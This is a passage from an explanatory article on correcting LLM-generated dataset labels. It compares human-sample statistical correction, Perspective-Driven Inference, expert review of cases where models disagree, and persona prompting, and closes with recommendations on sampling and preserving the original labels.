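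Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels. The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the 1,000 came from the same set that defined the correct conclusion and could make up as much as 70% of it. New labels from other people would not have this advantage.

Baumann and colleagues removed every item on which annotators disagreed, so their study doesn't measure how large the risk is for contested questions. It also tested labelling from scratch, whereas an audited dataset mixes human and model labels, with the model's labels concentrated on items where the two differed. The risk in an audited dataset could therefore be higher or lower than the study found.

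Baumann and colleagues advise researchers to choose models and prompts before the analysis, test whether the result holds for other choices, and report everything they tried. The record for an audit should therefore also list the models and prompts that the builders tested and rejected.

### When there is no single label to recover

These corrections need human labels to compare with the model's, and on a contested question the result depends on whose labels are used. If 40% of people find each comment in a dataset offensive, correcting the estimate with a sample of majority labels will bring it to 0%. Using individual people's labels avoids this, but the overall figure can still hide a large difference between groups, such as younger and older people.

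Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, therefore estimate a separate average for each group. Their method, Perspective-Driven Inference, spends more of the human budget on groups whose ratings the model predicts poorly:

1. A language model rates every text.
2. The researchers collect ratings from a random selection of people.
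3. A second program uses these ratings to learn how the model's error varies with a rater's age, gender, race and education.
4. The researchers collect further ratings in batches, favouring people for whom the program predicts a large error but leaving everyone some chance of selection. They retrain the program after each batch.
5. They weight each human rating by its chance of selection, as described above, and combine it with the model's ratings to estimate each group's average.

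The researchers tested the method on existing ratings of how polite emails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. In each of 20 trials, they could use 200 of the 1,000 human ratings for a task. The table shows the average error in percentage points for people aged 50 and over, the group that GPT-5.2 predicted least accurately, and for all three age groups combined.

| Method | Politeness: 50 and over / all ages | Offensiveness: 50 and over / all ages |
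|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, plain prompt | 11.46 / 7.48 | 27.90 / 20.11 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with worked examples | 16.31 / 7.52 | 24.54 / 14.21 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, told to adopt a persona | 12.87 / 7.02 | 28.40 / 19.68 |
| Correction with a uniform human sample | 13.63 / 6.35 | 5.64 / 3.86 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 11.23 / 7.10 | 5.24 / 6.04 |

On offensiveness, both corrections were far more accurate than the model alone. Most of this gain came from having any human ratings. Favouring the groups that the model predicted poorly reduced the error for older people by only another 0.4 points. On politeness, favouring these groups reduced the error by 2.4 points, but the model with a plain prompt was almost as accurate without any human ratings.

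Perspective-Driven Inference improved estimates for older people but worsened them for other groups. On offensiveness, its error for people aged 18 to 34 was 7.31 points, compared with 2.38 with a uniform sample. Mehrotra and colleagues state that the method is for improving estimates for particular groups and is not better overall.

The method also doesn't protect every small group. For offensiveness, it collected an average of 6.8 ratings from Black annotators, compared with 9.0 in the uniform sample. It collects ratings according to the model's predicted error, which can be high because the model misjudges a group or because the group's members disagree. Researchers who need a reliable estimate for a particular group could set a minimum number of ratings for it.

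In simulations, favouring some groups helped when people could label at least 20% of the items. It helped most when one group was small and the model was much less accurate for it. The result is still an average, so researchers need the individual ratings to see disagreement within a group.

### Sending experts the cases that divide models

A cheaper approach is to have several models label the data and to send experts only the cases where the models disagree. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this approach to improve the codebook for a project on what tutors say to students. Two experts had drafted the codebook and then spent six months revising it.

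Six models applied the first draft of the rules to 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers measured disagreement on each remark by the entropy of the models' labels, scaled so that 1 means all six differ. Each expert then labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained every choice, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol then used these explanations to rewrite the rules.

The researchers compared the codebooks by having the six models apply each one to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had labelled during the project.

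| Codebook | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| First draft | 53.4% |
| Experts' revision after six months | 57.8% |
| Experts edited rules proposed by a model | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions about disputed cases (best version) | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained disputed cases | 64.9% |

Labelling and explaining took each of the two experts about 2.8 hours. They already knew the project well and had labelled the test remarks themselves, so their explanations probably reflected what they had learned over six months of work. The 2.8 hours therefore doesn't show that a few hours can replace those months.

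Editing a model's proposed rules barely helped, which fits the evidence that reviewers anchor on suggestions. But the experts always edited first and labelled last, and spent less than an hour editing, so practice and effort may also explain the difference.

The method will miss any bias that the models share, because if all six make the same mistake, the disagreement score is zero and no expert sees the case. This is a real risk, since Kohli's nine models sometimes all chose an answer that the human majority had rejected. A similar proposal by Nakamura and colleagues includes a random sample for human review, which would catch some of these cases.

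Expert review suits a dataset labeled according to a policy, because the experts can clarify the rules. If the labels record opinions, the same procedure could replace many people's views with those of two experts.

### Asking a model to play different annotators

Persona prompting is cheaper still, because it needs no new human labels. The prompt describes a person, such as a young Muslim man who migrated to the UK, and asks the model to label as that person would. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 2 13B personas based on the real annotators of two datasets, one of tweets about Brexit and one of abusive conversations with chatbots.

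The personas agreed with each other much more than the human annotators did. On the Brexit tweets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the humans and between 0.58 and 0.81 for the personas, even though the researchers raised the model's randomness to increase variety. Only two of the eight personas for the chatbot conversations resembled any human annotator. On the Brexit tweets, the persona of a Muslim migrant man most resembled two annotators from the Western comparison group, not the Muslim and immigrant annotators.

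Mehrotra and colleagues found similar problems with eight models newer than Llama 2. Personas gave the least consistent results of the prompting methods they tested and were often the least accurate. When GPT-5.2 adopted the persona of people aged 35 to 49, the confidence interval for that group's average offensiveness rating missed the true value in all 20 trials. Okpala and Cheng's attempt to reduce bias by mentioning a tweet's dialect also backfired, so describing a group in the prompt is a poor substitute for asking its members.

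### What each safeguard protects

| Safeguard | Individual labels | Group estimates | Research conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction record | Yes, users can restore them | Only if it includes annotators' groups | Others can repeat the analysis with the original labels |
| Statistical correction with a random human sample | No | Only with enough labels from each group | Fewer false positives, but more missed effects |
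| Perspective-Driven Inference | No | Yes, for group averages | Only those that concern group averages |
| Expert review where models disagree | More consistent under a policy, but dissent may disappear | No | No guarantee |
| Persona prompting | No | Not reliably | No |

Builders can use one human sample to estimate how often the audit's flags are right, correct the overall rate and estimate group averages. They should draw the sample from both flagged and unflagged items, with known chances of selection, and recruit enough annotators from each group they want to study. The annotators should not see the model's labels, and the builders should keep every vote. Builders must also save the original labels before the audit begins, because they cannot use a sample to recover labels they have overwritten.
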